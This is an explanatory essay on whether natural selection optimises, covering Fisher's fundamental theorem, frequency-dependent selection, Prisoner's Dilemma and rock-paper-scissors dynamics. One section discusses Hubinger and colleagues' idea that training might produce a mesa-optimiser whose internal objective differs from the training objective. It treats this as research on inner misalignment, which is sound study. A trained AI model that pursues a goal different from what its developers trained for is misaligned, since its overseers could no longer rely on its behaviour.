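# Does natural selection produce optimisers, and what does the answer imply for the goals of trained AI systems?

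## What does it mean to say that evolution or an organism optimises?

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common in a population over generations. Biologists use it to explain intricate structures such as the vertebrate eye. They often describe it in terms of optimisation, saying that selection "maximises fitness" or that an animal behaves as if it were trying to leave as many descendants as it can. Machine-learning engineers also describe the training of AI systems as optimisation, and some writers on AI safety predict what goals trained systems will have by analogy with evolution.

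Biologists disagree about whether the language of optimisation fits evolution. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, describes a disagreement between two fields. Evolutionary ecologists, who study how behaviour and life cycles suit an environment, assume in their textbooks that selection maximises fitness. Most population geneticists, who work out mathematically how gene frequencies change, doubt that anyone can justify this assumption. Biologists disagree partly because people use "optimise" for several different claims, and some can be true when others are false.

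### Selection and fitness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry gives the conditions for the process as the geneticist Richard Lewontin stated them in 1970: individuals in a population vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and the advantage is heritable, so the offspring of successful parents tend to do well too. Darwin used wolves as an example. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they leave more pups, and the pups have long legs as well. After enough generations, the whole population is long-legged. Philosophers have found unusual cases that Lewontin's conditions don't clearly cover, such as two variants that have the same number of offspring but one breeds twice as fast, but the wolves are an ordinary case. Darwin compared the process to a breeder choosing which dogs to mate, though in nature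 there is no breeder.

Fitness is the expected reproductive success of an organism or gene variant in a stated environment. A zebra that can outrun lions has higher fitness than a slow one in the same herd, though it may still die young through bad luck. Sober (1996), in *Evolution and Optimality*, compares this to tossing two coins, one with a 90% chance of landing heads and the other with a 70% chance. The first coin may not land heads more often over ten tosses, but it almost certainly will over a thousand.

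Mean fitness is the average fitness of a population's members. If half a herd can expect three foals each and the other half two, mean fitness is 2.5.

Inclusive fitness, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced in 1964, adds an organism's effects on its own reproduction to its effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so an animal that gives up one offspring to help its full sister raise three more has a net gain of −1 + ½ × 3 = ½ offspring.

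Suppose, as Sober does for simplicity, that each zebra has a single parent and runs exactly as fast as that parent did. If fast zebras make up a share *p* of the herd and have fitness *w*, and mean fitness is *W*, their share after one generation of selection is *p* × *w*/*W*. If a tenth of the herd is fast, and fast zebras leave three foals each while slow ones leave two, *W* is 2.1 and the fast share rises from 10% to about 14%. A trait spreads in a given generation whenever its bearers are fitter than the current average, regardless of what happens to the average afterwards.

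Sober's next example shows why that matters. Imagine that fast zebras kick up more dust, and that lions find herds by looking for dust but then prefer to chase the slow zebras. Fast zebras always do better than their slow herd-mates, but every zebra does worse as the proportion of fast ones grows. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that in an all-slow herd each zebra leaves two foals and the first fast newcomer leaves three, while in an all-fast herd each zebra leaves one and a lone slow zebra would average half a foal. Selection then makes the whole herd fast and halves its mean fitness. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, meaning that a trait's success depends on which other traits are around and how common they are.

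### Three claims inside one word

Someone who says that "evolution optimises" may mean any of the following.

- *The process claim*: selection raises some quantity, usually mean fitness, as a population evolves.
- *The as-if claim*: evolved organisms behave as if they were maximising something, such as their own inclusive fitness.
- *The inner-search claim*: organisms contain a mechanism that goes through options, scores them against a goal represented inside the organism, and acts on the result.

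The process claim is about populations, the as-if claim is about behaviour, and the inner-search claim is about machinery. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, draws a similar line between process and organism. According to Wilson's review of Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha thinks biologists are often justified in treating an evolved organism as an agent with goals, but tend to over-reach when they treat selection itself as one. He gives the justified example of a cactus, whose spines biologists can call a strategy against grazing animals without supposing that the plant has a mind.

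Gardner (2019), also responding to Okasha, argues that the agent concept is justified if it leads biologists to hypotheses they can test. This defends the as-if claim as a working tool and leaves open what goes on inside the organism. Some authors go further and hold that every organism, with or without a brain, has a capacity for goal-directed activity that neither physiology nor selection can explain. The as-if claim doesn't depend on this idea, which the paper *Biological agency* rejects as theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology.

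### A bacterium and a rat

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is a good test case because its behaviour looks purposeful and its machinery is simple. It swims in nearly straight runs of about one second, separated by tumbles of about a tenth of a second that point it in a new direction. *Run-and-tumble particles learning chemotaxis* describes how its chemical network compares nutrient concentrations over short stretches of time. Runs in the favourable direction last longer, so the bacterium's random walk drifts towards food.

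Vergassola's *Bacterial strategies for chemotaxis response* reports that the response biologists observe in bacteria is the one that guarantees the highest minimum uptake of attractant, whatever the attractant's distribution. By that measure, the bacterium is an excellent as-if maximiser. But it has only one response, with a short chemical memory, and does not compare that response with alternatives. The physicist makes that comparison when calculating which response is best.

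*The Bacterial Chemotactic Response Reflects a Compromise* uses different performance criteria, one for the bacterium's transient behaviour and one for its steady state. A response that does best on one does badly on the other, but a combination of the two criteria also yields a response close to the measured one. Two different "goals" therefore fit the same bacterium about equally well, which shows that an as-if description can be accurate without identifying a single goal that the organism pursues.

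According to one account, set out in *Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms*, the brain of a rat in a maze first predicts where each available route leads and then values each predicted outcome by the animal's present needs, which is an inner search in the full sense. *Wandering tales* describes an experiment in which rats learned 36 locations in an open field, one of which held a reward. From randomly chosen starting points, they worked out routes to the reward that they had never travelled, and activity in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in spatial memory, anticipated their path. In people, the evidence for a represented goal is more direct. *Goal-oriented representations in the human hippocampus during planning and navigation* (2023) discusses work by Brown and colleagues, who could identify a person's intended destination from brain scans taken while the person planned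 a route in virtual reality.

The rat case is less clear than it first looks. *Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms* acknowledges that little is known about how the brain links a predicted outcome to a particular action. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) reports that new routes to a stable goal don't require a working hippocampus, so a novel route alone can't prove that a hippocampal preview produced it. Still, researchers have evidence of prediction and valuation inside the rat, whereas they can explain the bacterium's performance without either.

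The forum post *Optimisation* draws the same contrast between behaviour that selection has shaped to reach an outcome and behaviour guided by predictions about the outcome. A population of bacteria that evolves resistance to an antibiotic is an example of the first, and a hacker who finds a way into a secure system is an example of the second. According to the post, the distinction matters in practice because a predictor can work out a new way to its goal in unfamiliar conditions, while behaviour that was merely selected tends to go wrong. The post supports this with examples but no measurements.

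### Four ways to maximise fitness

Birch makes the process claim and the as-if claim more precise by asking two questions. The first is whether the fitness that increases is the population's average or the individual's own. The second is whether the claim concerns where a population comes to rest or which way it moves before then. The possible answers combine to give four principles, which Birch labels MAX-A to MAX-D.

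| | Where the population rests | Which way it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness | MAX-A: a population is at a stable equilibrium exactly when its mean fitness is at a maximum | MAX-B: selection reliably pushes mean fitness upwards, even if other factors stop it short of the maximum |
| Individual fitness | MAX-C: a population is at a stable equilibrium exactly when every organism has the feasible trait that maximises its own fitness | MAX-D: selection reliably pushes the population towards the state that MAX-C describes |

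"Feasible" does real work here. As Sober notes, no one who builds optimality models expects zebras to evolve machine guns.

The columns are independent. A population might climb reliably but stall halfway up a slope, or it might be stable at every peak but have no tendency to reach one. The rows are also independent, as the dusty zebras show. Their mean fitness falls throughout and ends at its lowest point, so both mean-fitness principles fail. But both individual-fitness principles hold, because selection moves the herd steadily towards a state in which each zebra has the better of the two available speeds, given how the others run. Birch thinks the main attraction of MAX-C is that it allows for a Nash equilibrium, a state in which each party does the best it can given what the others are doing, even if they all fare badly.

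Sickle-cell anaemia is a problem for the individual versions. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene variant do best because they resist malaria. People with two copies develop the anaemia, and people with none lack the protection. Parents who each have one copy keep having some children with two copies or none, so the population settles into a mixture in which many people don't have the fittest trait. Birch regards all four principles as contested. None of them requires inner search, and a population of bacteria could satisfy all four.

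### Training, and a stricter definition

A neural network turns an input into an output through many arithmetical operations that depend on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. To train it, engineers choose a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the ones they want. An algorithm called gradient descent calculates the direction in which to change each parameter to lower the loss, shifts every parameter slightly in that direction, and repeats this many times. In symbols, each step changes the parameters θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to each parameter, and η sets the size of the step. Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead of a loss, and training adjusts the parameters to increase the expected total reward. Once training stops, the network computes its outputs from the fixed parameters, without using the loss.

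In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) proposed a definition for deciding whether a system, such as a trained network, is an optimiser. A system is an optimiser if it searches internally through a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, strategies) for those that score high on an objective function "that is explicitly represented within the system". Their example of a non-optimiser is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very well but searches for nothing; the optimiser is the person who designed it. The definition depends on the algorithm the system runs. They point out that behaviour can't decide the matter, because one can always invent an objective that fits it, such as "behave like a bottle cap" for a bottle cap.

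By this definition gradient descent is an optimiser, since it searches through possible parameters. An image classifier it produces generally isn't one. But training could produce a network that runs its own search, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser, and the objective of that search might differ from the training objective. They draw the same distinction among living things. Plants carry out rules of thumb that evolution has selected, while humans also search and plan. In this comparison, evolution corresponds to gradient descent, and its objective is inclusive fitness. In a footnote, they call the comparison an "evocative analogy" and to some extent an existence proof, but warn that it won't survive close scrutiny.

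The forum post *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* tests evolution against the definition. Evolution is a change in gene frequencies, and no separate system does the optimising. Fitness isn't written down anywhere in nature, whereas a loss function is written into a training program. The post adds that the direction of selection shifts as the population changes, so evolution can go in loops.

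A commenter replied that an explicit objective makes no difference to what a process does. The line of code `y *= 1.5 - x*y*y/2`, run repeatedly from a reasonable starting value, brings *y* ever closer to 1/√*x*. With *x* = 4 and a start of 0.4, it gives 0.472, then 0.498, approaching 0.5. This minimises an error that the code never mentions or computes. The commenter also brought up AlphaZero, a game-playing program that trains against itself. Its opponent, and therefore the best play, changes at every step, yet nobody would deny that its training is optimisation. The post's author conceded much of this but maintained one difference: a programmer can find and edit the rule for checkmate in AlphaZero's training system, whereas no environment contains an editable rule for fitness.

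The commenter makes the stronger case on explicit representation, where the definition looks too strict. The looser test they suggested is whether one can work out the objective from the mechanics of the process without first running it to see where it ends up. This is easy for the short line of code. For evolution, it means finding a quantity that the rules of inheritance and reproduction reliably push upwards, and mean fitness doesn't always qualify, as the example of the dusty zebras showed. The argument over definitions therefore leads back to what selection does, and to which of the three claims follows from variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success alone: that some quantity rises, that organisms behave as if they were maximising one, or that they run an internal search for it.

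## Does natural selection always raise fitness?

Natural selection does not always raise fitness, as the dusty zebras showed. Population geneticists have found one simple case in which mean fitness reliably rises, and they know fairly exactly which assumptions this result depends on. In 1930, the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published a more general theorem. It is correct but covers only part of the change in mean fitness, although at first sight it looks like a proof that mean fitness always rises. Biologists disagree about what that part represents.

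### One gene with fixed fitnesses

Most animals and plants carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent. Suppose a gene has two variants, A and S, so an individual's genotype is AA, AS or SS. Suppose also that each genotype has a fixed chance of surviving, whatever the rest of the population is like, and that the survivors mate at random. If a share *q* of the copies in the population are S, a newborn is AA with probability (1 − *q*)², AS with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*) and SS with probability *q*².

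Let AA have a fitness of 0.9, AS 1.0 and SS 0.2. These numbers are invented, but their order is that of the sickle-cell variant where malaria is common. Geneticists call this pattern heterozygote advantage, a heterozygote being an individual with two different variants. Mean fitness is

*W* = 0.9(1 − *q*)² + 2*q*(1 − *q*) + 0.2*q*² = 0.9 + 0.2*q* − 0.9*q*².

Plotted against *q*, mean fitness has a single peak of about 0.911 at *q* = 1/9, or about 11%. Selection takes the population to this peak from either side. If S starts at 30%, mean fitness is 0.879; one generation later, S is down to about 26% and mean fitness is up to 0.891. If S starts at 1%, it slowly becomes more common. At the peak, the two variants have the same average fitness. Of every nine A copies, eight are paired with another A and one with an S, so their average fitness is 8/9 × 0.9 + 1/9 × 1.0 = 0.911. For S copies, it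 is 8/9 × 1.0 + 1/9 × 0.2, which is also 0.911.

Bourrat (2020), in *Adaptation, Local Frequency-Dependent and Global Frequency-Independent Selection*, gives a short derivation of why the population climbs. With two variants, the change in *q* over one generation is

Δ*q* = [*q*(1 − *q*) / 2*W*] × d*W*/d*q*,

where d*W*/d*q* is the slope of the hill. The bracket is positive as long as both variants are present, so *q* increases where the hill slopes up and decreases where it slopes down. Biologists call this Wright's formula, after the American geneticist Sewall Wright, who pictured evolution as a climb through an "adaptive landscape" of peaks and valleys. The sign of the slope only settles the direction, and a large enough step might in principle carry a population over the top and down the far side. Birch cites proofs from 1959 that mean fitness does rise under these assumptions, and Bourrat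 notes that the mathematician John Kingman extended the result to genes with more than two variants.

Even when mean fitness is at its peak, most individuals don't have the best genotype. About 79% are AA, with a fitness of 0.9, while 20% are AS and a little over 1% are SS. A population made up entirely of AS individuals would have a mean fitness of 1, but a quarter of their children would be AA and a quarter SS, so mean fitness would drop to 0.775 after one round of mating. The peak of 0.911 is therefore the best that a randomly mating population can sustain, which leaves open whether its members are maximising anything. The drop to 0.775 also shows that mean fitness is only guaranteed to rise if the genotypes are already in the proportions that random mating produces.

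### Two genes

Natural selection is no longer guaranteed to raise fitness when fitness depends on how two genes interact, because recombination reshuffles genes during sexual reproduction.

In a simple example, organisms carry a single copy of each of two genes. One gene has variants A and a, and the other has variants B and b. The combinations AB and ab have a fitness of 1, while the mismatched combinations Ab and aB have a fitness of 0.5. Half the population is AB and half is ab, so mean fitness is 1. The organisms then mate at random, and each offspring inherits each gene independently, with an equal chance of getting it from either parent. Half of the matings are between an AB and an ab, and half of the offspring from those matings are mismatched. A quarter of the new generation is therefore mismatched, and mean fitness falls to 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875.

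Selection didn't cause the first drop in mean fitness, since all the parents were equally fit. In each later generation, selection removes mismatched individuals but mating produces new ones, and mean fitness keeps falling, to about 0.84 and then towards 0.82. It stays there as long as AB and ab are exactly equally common. If one becomes slightly more common, its lead grows by about a fifth per generation until it takes over, and mean fitness climbs back to 1. The loss in this example would therefore probably be temporary, but during the decline one couldn't say that selection was raising mean fitness.

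The statistician P. A. P. Moran proved the general point for the standard two-gene model in 1964. Deakin (1973), in *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model*, lists Moran's three results, and the toy example illustrates each of them.

- Mean fitness doesn't depend only on how common each gene variant is. In the example, A and B are each at 50% both before and after the first mating, yet mean fitness is 1 before and 0.875 after.
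- The states in which a population rests are not, in general, the peaks of mean fitness, or even flat places. At 0.82, the balanced population would be fitter if it had fewer mismatched members, but it stays where it is.
- Mean fitness may fall from one generation to the next.

Moran thought that this discredited the whole idea of an adaptive landscape. Birch reports that Warren Ewens in 1968 and Samuel Karlin in 1975 found similar results, and explains their common cause. A gene variant spreads if its current bearers do better on average than everyone else, but their offspring carry it in new combinations, where it may be harmful. That later harm has no effect on selection in the parents' generation. The problem arises from epistasis, the dependence of one gene's effect on another. If the effects of the two genes simply added up, reshuffling them would leave mean fitness unchanged.

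Even when selection doesn't steadily raise mean fitness, it can steadily improve another quantity. Hastings (1987), in *Monotonic Change of the Mean Phenotype in Two-Locus Models*, studied a class of two-gene models in which an intermediate value of some trait is best. In these models, the population's average trait value moves towards that optimum every generation, but mean fitness does not change steadily.

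### A game in which everyone ends up worse off

The discussion so far has assumed that each genotype's fitness is fixed. Drossel, in *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*, points out that this is generally false. Fitness changes with the climate, the make-up of the population, and the predators, parasites and competitors around it. A fixed landscape can still be a good approximation over short periods, or in a laboratory where conditions stay constant for many generations.

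The Prisoner's Dilemma shows what can happen when fitness depends on what others do. Organisms meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators have 3 offspring each, and two defectors have 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector has 5 offspring and the cooperator has none. Each offspring behaves as its single parent did.

If a share *d* of the population defects, a cooperator averages 3(1 − *d*) offspring and a defector averages 5(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 5 − 4*d*. Defectors always spread, because the difference, 2 − *d*, is positive at every value of *d*. But the population's mean number of offspring is 3 − *d* − *d*², which falls as *d* rises. It is 3 when everyone cooperates, 2.25 when half the population defects, and 1 when everyone defects. There is no sex or recombination in this example, and selection is the only thing changing the population.

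Svensson and Connallon (2018), in *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue*, credit Wright with first noticing that frequency-dependent selection can lower mean fitness. They write the rate of change of mean fitness as the sum of two terms. The first is the variance in fitness between types, which is never negative. The second is the average change in the types' fitnesses as their frequencies shift, which can be positive or negative. Mean fitness falls when the second term is negative and larger in size than the first.

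In their worked example, type A's fitness falls as it becomes more common, while type B's is constant. Suppose, for illustration, that A's fitness is 2 − *p*, where *p* is A's share of the population, and B's is 1.5. A spreads until it makes up half the population, when the two fitnesses are equal. Selection favours A throughout this spread, but mean fitness rises from 1.5 to 1.5625 when A reaches a quarter of the population, then falls back to 1.5. At *p* = 0.4, for instance, the variance term contributes +0.0024 and the other term −0.0096, so mean fitness falls.

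Bourrat argues that such cases aren't rare in nature, and cites the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith, who gave disease, predation, resource use and variable behaviour as ordinary sources of frequency-dependent selection.

However, falling mean fitness doesn't have to end in extinction. As numbers shrink, there is often more food or space for each survivor. Svensson and Connallon describe an older model with crowding in which every population that survives ends up just replacing itself, so mean fitness reaches the same value whatever selection has done. They suggest that the size a population can sustain may be a more informative measure. Frequency dependence can even increase that size. If two types live on completely different resources, a mixed population in the symmetric version of the model grows to twice the size of a population with one type. In their own model of a population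 adapting to a deteriorating environment, frequency-dependent selection helps when it pushes in the same direction as the environment does, but in most of the scenarios they consider, it lowers the fastest environmental change the population can survive.

### Fisher's fundamental theorem

According to Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection", a population's rate of increase in fitness at any time equals its genetic variance in fitness at that time. Fisher compared the theorem to the second law of thermodynamics. Since a variance can't be negative, the theorem seems to imply that mean fitness never falls, which would establish the principle that Birch calls MAX-B. Wright read it as support for his picture of populations climbing to fitness peaks. Fisher objected strongly to this reading, and in 1941 he constructed an example of a population whose mean fitness falls.

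Wright and Fisher also had different aims for their theories. According to *Wright’s adaptive landscape versus Fisher’s fundamental theorem* (2011), Wright spent decades refining his adaptive landscape to support his "shifting balance" theory of evolutionary change and diversity, and he disagreed with Fisher mainly about how much random fluctuations in small populations matter to adaptation.

For about forty years, few people could make sense of the theorem, and some geneticists decided that it held only under special conditions. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, argued that Fisher had been right but had explained himself terribly. Price found missing definitions, typographical errors and, in the 1958 edition of Fisher's book, an old version of the derivation printed directly before the new one that was probably meant to replace it. He concluded that the theorem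 covers only the part of the change in mean fitness that Fisher attributed to natural selection, not the total change.

Identifying that part requires Fisher's notion of an average effect, which is roughly how much fitness would change on average if we gave a random individual one more copy of a gene variant in place of another. More exactly, we give each variant a number β, predict each individual's fitness by adding the β's of its two copies of the gene, and choose the β's that minimise the total squared error of these predictions. The variance of the predicted fitnesses is the additive genetic variance, σ²ₐ. It leaves out any variation in fitness that comes from particular combinations of genes.

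Mean fitness is then *W* = 2Σ*p*ᵢβᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the frequency of variant *i*. From one generation to the next, the frequencies change to *p*′ᵢ, and the average effects may change too, to β′ᵢ. The total change in mean fitness is 2Σ(*p*′ᵢβ′ᵢ − *p*ᵢβᵢ). Fisher's partial change holds the average effects at their old values and lets only the frequencies change:

partial change = 2Σ(*p*′ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)βᵢ = σ²ₐ / *W*.

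*On the interpretation and relevance of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Ewens and Lessard, 2015) gives this version, which applies to separate generations. Both σ²ₐ and *W* refer to the parents' generation. Fisher's own version uses continuous time and does not divide by *W*.

We can test the theorem on the Prisoner's Dilemma, using the population in which half defect. Defectors have 3 offspring and cooperators have 1.5, so the mean is 2.25. The variance is 0.5625, all of it additive because offspring copy their parent. The theorem therefore gives a partial change of 0.5625/2.25 = 0.25. A direct calculation gives the same result. In the next generation two thirds defect, and if the payoffs had stayed at 3 and 1.5, the mean would have been 2.5, which is 0.25 higher. But the payoffs fall because everyone now meets more defectors, and the actual mean is 1.89. The total change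 is −0.36, made up of the +0.25 that the theorem describes and the −0.61 from the lower payoffs, which it leaves out.

The theorem uses only the additive part of the variance in fitness. In the heterozygote-advantage population at its 11% equilibrium, individuals still differ a good deal in fitness, with a total variance of about 0.008. But the two variants do equally well on average, so the additive variance is zero and the theorem correctly gives a partial change of zero.

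Price explained that Fisher counted everything outside the partial change as a change in the environment. The environment included the weather, other species and the genes' own surroundings, so even a shift in gene frequencies gave each gene a new environment. On this reading, selection always acts to improve a population's fitness "to live under the conditions that existed an instant earlier". Because conditions keep changing, the improvements need not accumulate, and Price thought mean fitness was about as likely to fall under natural selection as to rise. Fisher would not have minded, because he knew that no species can grow or shrink for long without overrunning the earth or dying out. The total change in mean fitness must therefore stay near zero, and he was more interested in the separate forces behind it.

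Price thought the theorem was probably the most anyone had yet said correctly about increases in fitness under realistic conditions, but he was disappointed by its moving standard and wanted a theorem about fitness measured by a fixed one. The moving standard also limits what the theorem can predict. Diamant's *Evolutionary and Ecological Processes Determining the Properties of the G Matrix* summarises an analysis by Steinar Engen and Bernt-Erik Sæther, who found that biologists can't use the theorem to infer how fast a population will respond to a changing environment, because mutation, chance and environmental fluctuations all counteract the gains in fitness.

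### Is the partial change the effect of selection?

Biologists now largely agree on the mathematics but disagree on whether Fisher was entitled to call his partial change the change due to natural selection. Alan Grafen and Steven Frank think he was, while Ewens and Birch disagree.

*The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Grafen, 2018) makes the case with an example adapted from Ewens and Lessard. Three genotypes have fitnesses of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 and make up 20%, 40% and 40% of a population. In one version the organisms mate at random, and in the other each one fertilises itself. The parents leave the same numbers of offspring in both versions, so selection ought to be equally strong. Fisher's partial change is the same in both, but the total change is three times as large in one version as in the other.

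| | Fisher's partial change | Change from regrouping the genes | Total change in mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mating | +0.01143 | −0.00407 | +0.00736 |
| Self-fertilisation | +0.01143 | +0.01057 | +0.02200 |

Grafen then supposes that the three numbers are heights and that all the organisms are equally fit, so there is no selection. Mean height still changes in the first year, by −0.004 under random mating and +0.010 under self-fertilisation, only because mating regroups the genes. A measure of selection should be zero when there is no selection. Fisher's partial change meets this requirement, unlike the total change.

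Grafen also describes a population whose size can't change because space is limited. Every year its members average exactly one surviving offspring each, so the total change in mean fitness is always zero. Adaptations would still evolve as they would in any other population, which is a good reason not to use the total change to measure how much selection is occurring.

Grafen also has to exclude changes in each genotype's fitness, which caused the −0.61 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. He appeals to Darwin, arguing that selection is a mechanical process without foresight and that these changes come after it has acted. An earlier objection by Birch applies to this step. Selection changes gene frequencies, which often alters the average effects of genes, so the part that Fisher leaves out may also be a consequence of selection. Bourrat makes the same point by distinguishing selection's direct effect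 on mean fitness, which is never negative, from its indirect effect, which can cancel or outweigh the direct one.

As a compromise, Okasha proposes that the partial change is what selection would do in a constant environment, counting the surrounding genes as part of that environment. Birch replies that this is empty in the cases that matter. Selection can't act without changing gene frequencies, so when fitness depends on frequencies or on combinations of genes, selection always changes the environment too. He prefers a reading taken from Ewens, that the partial change is the part of the change that can be calculated without knowing who mates with whom. Grafen's table fits that description perfectly, though it doesn't make the partial change a measure of anything causal.

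Grafen seems to be right about the regrouping of genes, which happens with or without selection. His argument about changing fitnesses is weaker. Selection favours defectors, and their spread lowers everyone's payoff, so the drop is an effect of selection even though it comes a generation later. Ewens and Lessard replied to Grafen in *The left-hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2019). The abstract of *The fundamental theorem of natural selection* (2024) describes Fisher's result as certainly the most controversial in the classical, forward-looking theory of population genetics.

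Bourrat worries that complex adaptations become hard to explain if the link between selection and rising fitness is this loose. He tries to restore the link by considering many separate local populations together. He argues that although a trait's fitness may depend on its frequency within each population, its average fitness across a very large number of them is nearly constant, so selection does raise mean fitness. This would work for a trait whose bearers do well among most of the individuals they meet. It's harder to see how it helps with defection, which would spread in every local population and so lower the average that is supposed to stay constant.

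Whoever is right about the word "selection", the partial changes don't measure how much fitter a population has become. Suppose the Prisoner's Dilemma population goes from all cooperators to all defectors in very small steps. Fisher's partial change is positive at every step, and these changes add up to +1.5. The changes that the theorem leaves out add up to −3.5, so mean fitness falls from 3 to 1. With three strategies, a population can go through a long series of positive partial changes and return to where it began, with the same mean fitness.

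## How can selection go round in circles, and when can it not?

Selection goes round in circles when each type creates conditions that favour the next, and the last creates conditions that favour the first. Fitter types spread at every moment, but the population keeps returning to where it started. Three types are enough, and biologists usually model them as a game of rock-paper-scissors. Circling is impossible if every available type has a fixed score and types with higher scores always replace types with lower ones. *When Does Evolution Optimize?* (Metz, Mylius and Diekmann, 1996) gives the exact condition for such a score to exist, which is a demanding one.

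### Rock, paper, scissors

The standard model of selection among competing types is the replicator equation. If type *i* makes up a share *x*ᵢ of the population and has a payoff of *f*ᵢ, its share changes at the rate

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*),

where *f̄* is the average payoff in the population. "Payoff" here means births minus deaths per head. The equation is only arithmetic: if a type's numbers grow at 5% a year and the whole population grows at 3%, the type's share grows at 2%. It is the continuous-time version of the rule that gave the share of fast zebras in the next generation. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, call it the most natural choice for biological applications, since one can derive it by assuming that payoffs translate directly into reproductive success. It leaves out mutation and chance, and it assumes that offspring copy their parents.

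Two types can't go in circles under this equation. The share of one type can only rise or fall, and at each value the equation allows only one direction, so the population never returns to a share it has left. With three types, cycles are possible.

Suppose that rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock. A win is worth *a*, a loss costs *b* and a draw changes nothing. If *R*, *S* and *P* are the shares of rock, scissors and paper, and individuals meet at random, the payoffs are

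- rock: *aS* − *bP*
- scissors: *aP* − *bR*
- paper: *aR* − *bS*.

The average payoff is (*a* − *b*)(*RS* + *SP* + *PR*), because every meeting between different types has one winner and one loser. The table shows how fast each share is changing in a population with 50% rock, 30% scissors and 20% paper. The last column shows how fast the product of the three shares is changing.

| | Rock | Scissors | Paper | Product of the shares |
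|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 2, *b* = 1 | +9% | −41% | +39% | +7% |
| *a* = 1, *b* = 1 | +10% | −30% | +20% | 0 |
| *a* = 1, *b* = 2 | +21% | −49% | +21% | −7% |

In all three rows, rock is common, so paper is spreading and scissors are declining. Once paper becomes common, scissors recover, and then rock does.

The product of the shares tells us whether these swings get smaller or larger. It is greatest, at 1/27, when the three types are equally common, and it falls towards zero as any of them disappears. Its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of the three shares, which works out as

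(*a* − *b*) × ½[(*R* − *S*)² + (*S* − *P*)² + (*P* − *R*)²].

The part in square brackets is positive unless the types are equally common, so whether the product rises or falls depends on whether a win adds more than a loss takes away. If *a* is greater than *b*, the product keeps rising and the population spirals in to an even mix. If *a* equals *b*, the product never changes, and the population goes round the same loop forever. If *a* is less than *b*, the population spirals outwards until it cycles repeatedly through being nearly all rock, nearly all paper and nearly all scissors. Each of these spells lasts about *b*/*a* times as long as the one before. The equation never quite eliminates a type, but a real population is finite, so one type would eventually die out during a long spell. If scissors died out first, paper would take over for good, because only scissors can beat it.

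The fitter types increase their share at every moment in all three cases. When the population circles forever, Fisher's partial change stays positive, but the average payoff stays at zero because each win cancels a loss. The average payoff is highest at the even mix, but it doesn't rise steadily as the population moves towards that mix. At the shares in the first row of the table, it is falling slightly.

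Szabó and Fáth contrast games with physical systems. A physical system typically settles at a maximum or minimum of a single function, on a landscape that stays fixed. A game has about as many functions to maximise as it has players, and each player's moves reshape the landscape for the others. They describe potential games, which can be rewritten as the maximisation of a single function, as an exception. Biologists have described lizards and bacteria that play versions of rock-paper-scissors.

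### Scoring the types

Metz and his co-authors defined an optimisation principle to make precise the idea that selection maximises some hidden quantity even as it goes round in circles. An optimisation principle is a function that gives each possible type a score, such that the highest-scoring available type is the outcome of evolution *under any constraint on which types are available*.

No score can satisfy the constraint clause in rock-paper-scissors. If only rock and paper are available, the population ends up all paper, so paper must score higher than rock. By the same argument, scissors must score higher than paper, and rock must score higher than scissors. Rock would then have to score higher than itself, which is impossible.

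Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011), in *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?*, explain why the function should have to work under every constraint. A function that only has to peak where evolution ends up always exists, but it is useless, because we could work out the endpoint by some other method and then draw any curve with its peak there.

An optimisation principle scores types, not whole populations. When *a* is greater than *b*, the product of the three shares always rises, but it doesn't rank the types. Similarly, in the sickle-cell example from population genetics, mean fitness climbs to a peak, but no score can rank the two gene variants, because each spreads when it is rare. Metz and Geritz (2016), in *Frequency dependence 3.0*, therefore classify this as strong frequency dependence at the level of the gene, although population geneticists treat it as a case of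 fixed fitnesses.

### Invasion fitness

To say in general when a score exists, we need a measure of whether one type can displace another. We use invasion fitness, *s*(*Y*|*X*), which is the long-run growth rate per head of a rare mutant *Y* in the environment that an established population of type *X* creates.

Here, as in Metz and Geritz, "environment" includes everything outside an individual that affects its births, its deaths or its effects on others, such as the weather and the number of neighbours. The mutant is so rare at first that its own effect on the environment is negligible. If *s*(*Y*|*X*) is positive, the mutant has some chance of spreading, though the first few carriers may die through bad luck. If it is zero or negative, a lone mutant has no chance of spreading in a very large population. A resident's invasion fitness against itself, *s*(*X*|*X*), is always zero, because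 an established population neither grows without limit nor dies out.

In rock-paper-scissors, members of an all-rock population always draw, so their payoff is zero. A lone paper mutant wins every encounter and has an invasion fitness of *a*, while a lone scissors mutant has −*b*. These values assume that something keeps the total population size steady by killing all types equally. Paper can therefore invade rock, scissors can invade paper and rock can invade scissors, whatever the sizes of *a* and *b*. Because these invasions form a cycle, there is no optimisation principle, and a population can settle at the even mix without having maximised any score.

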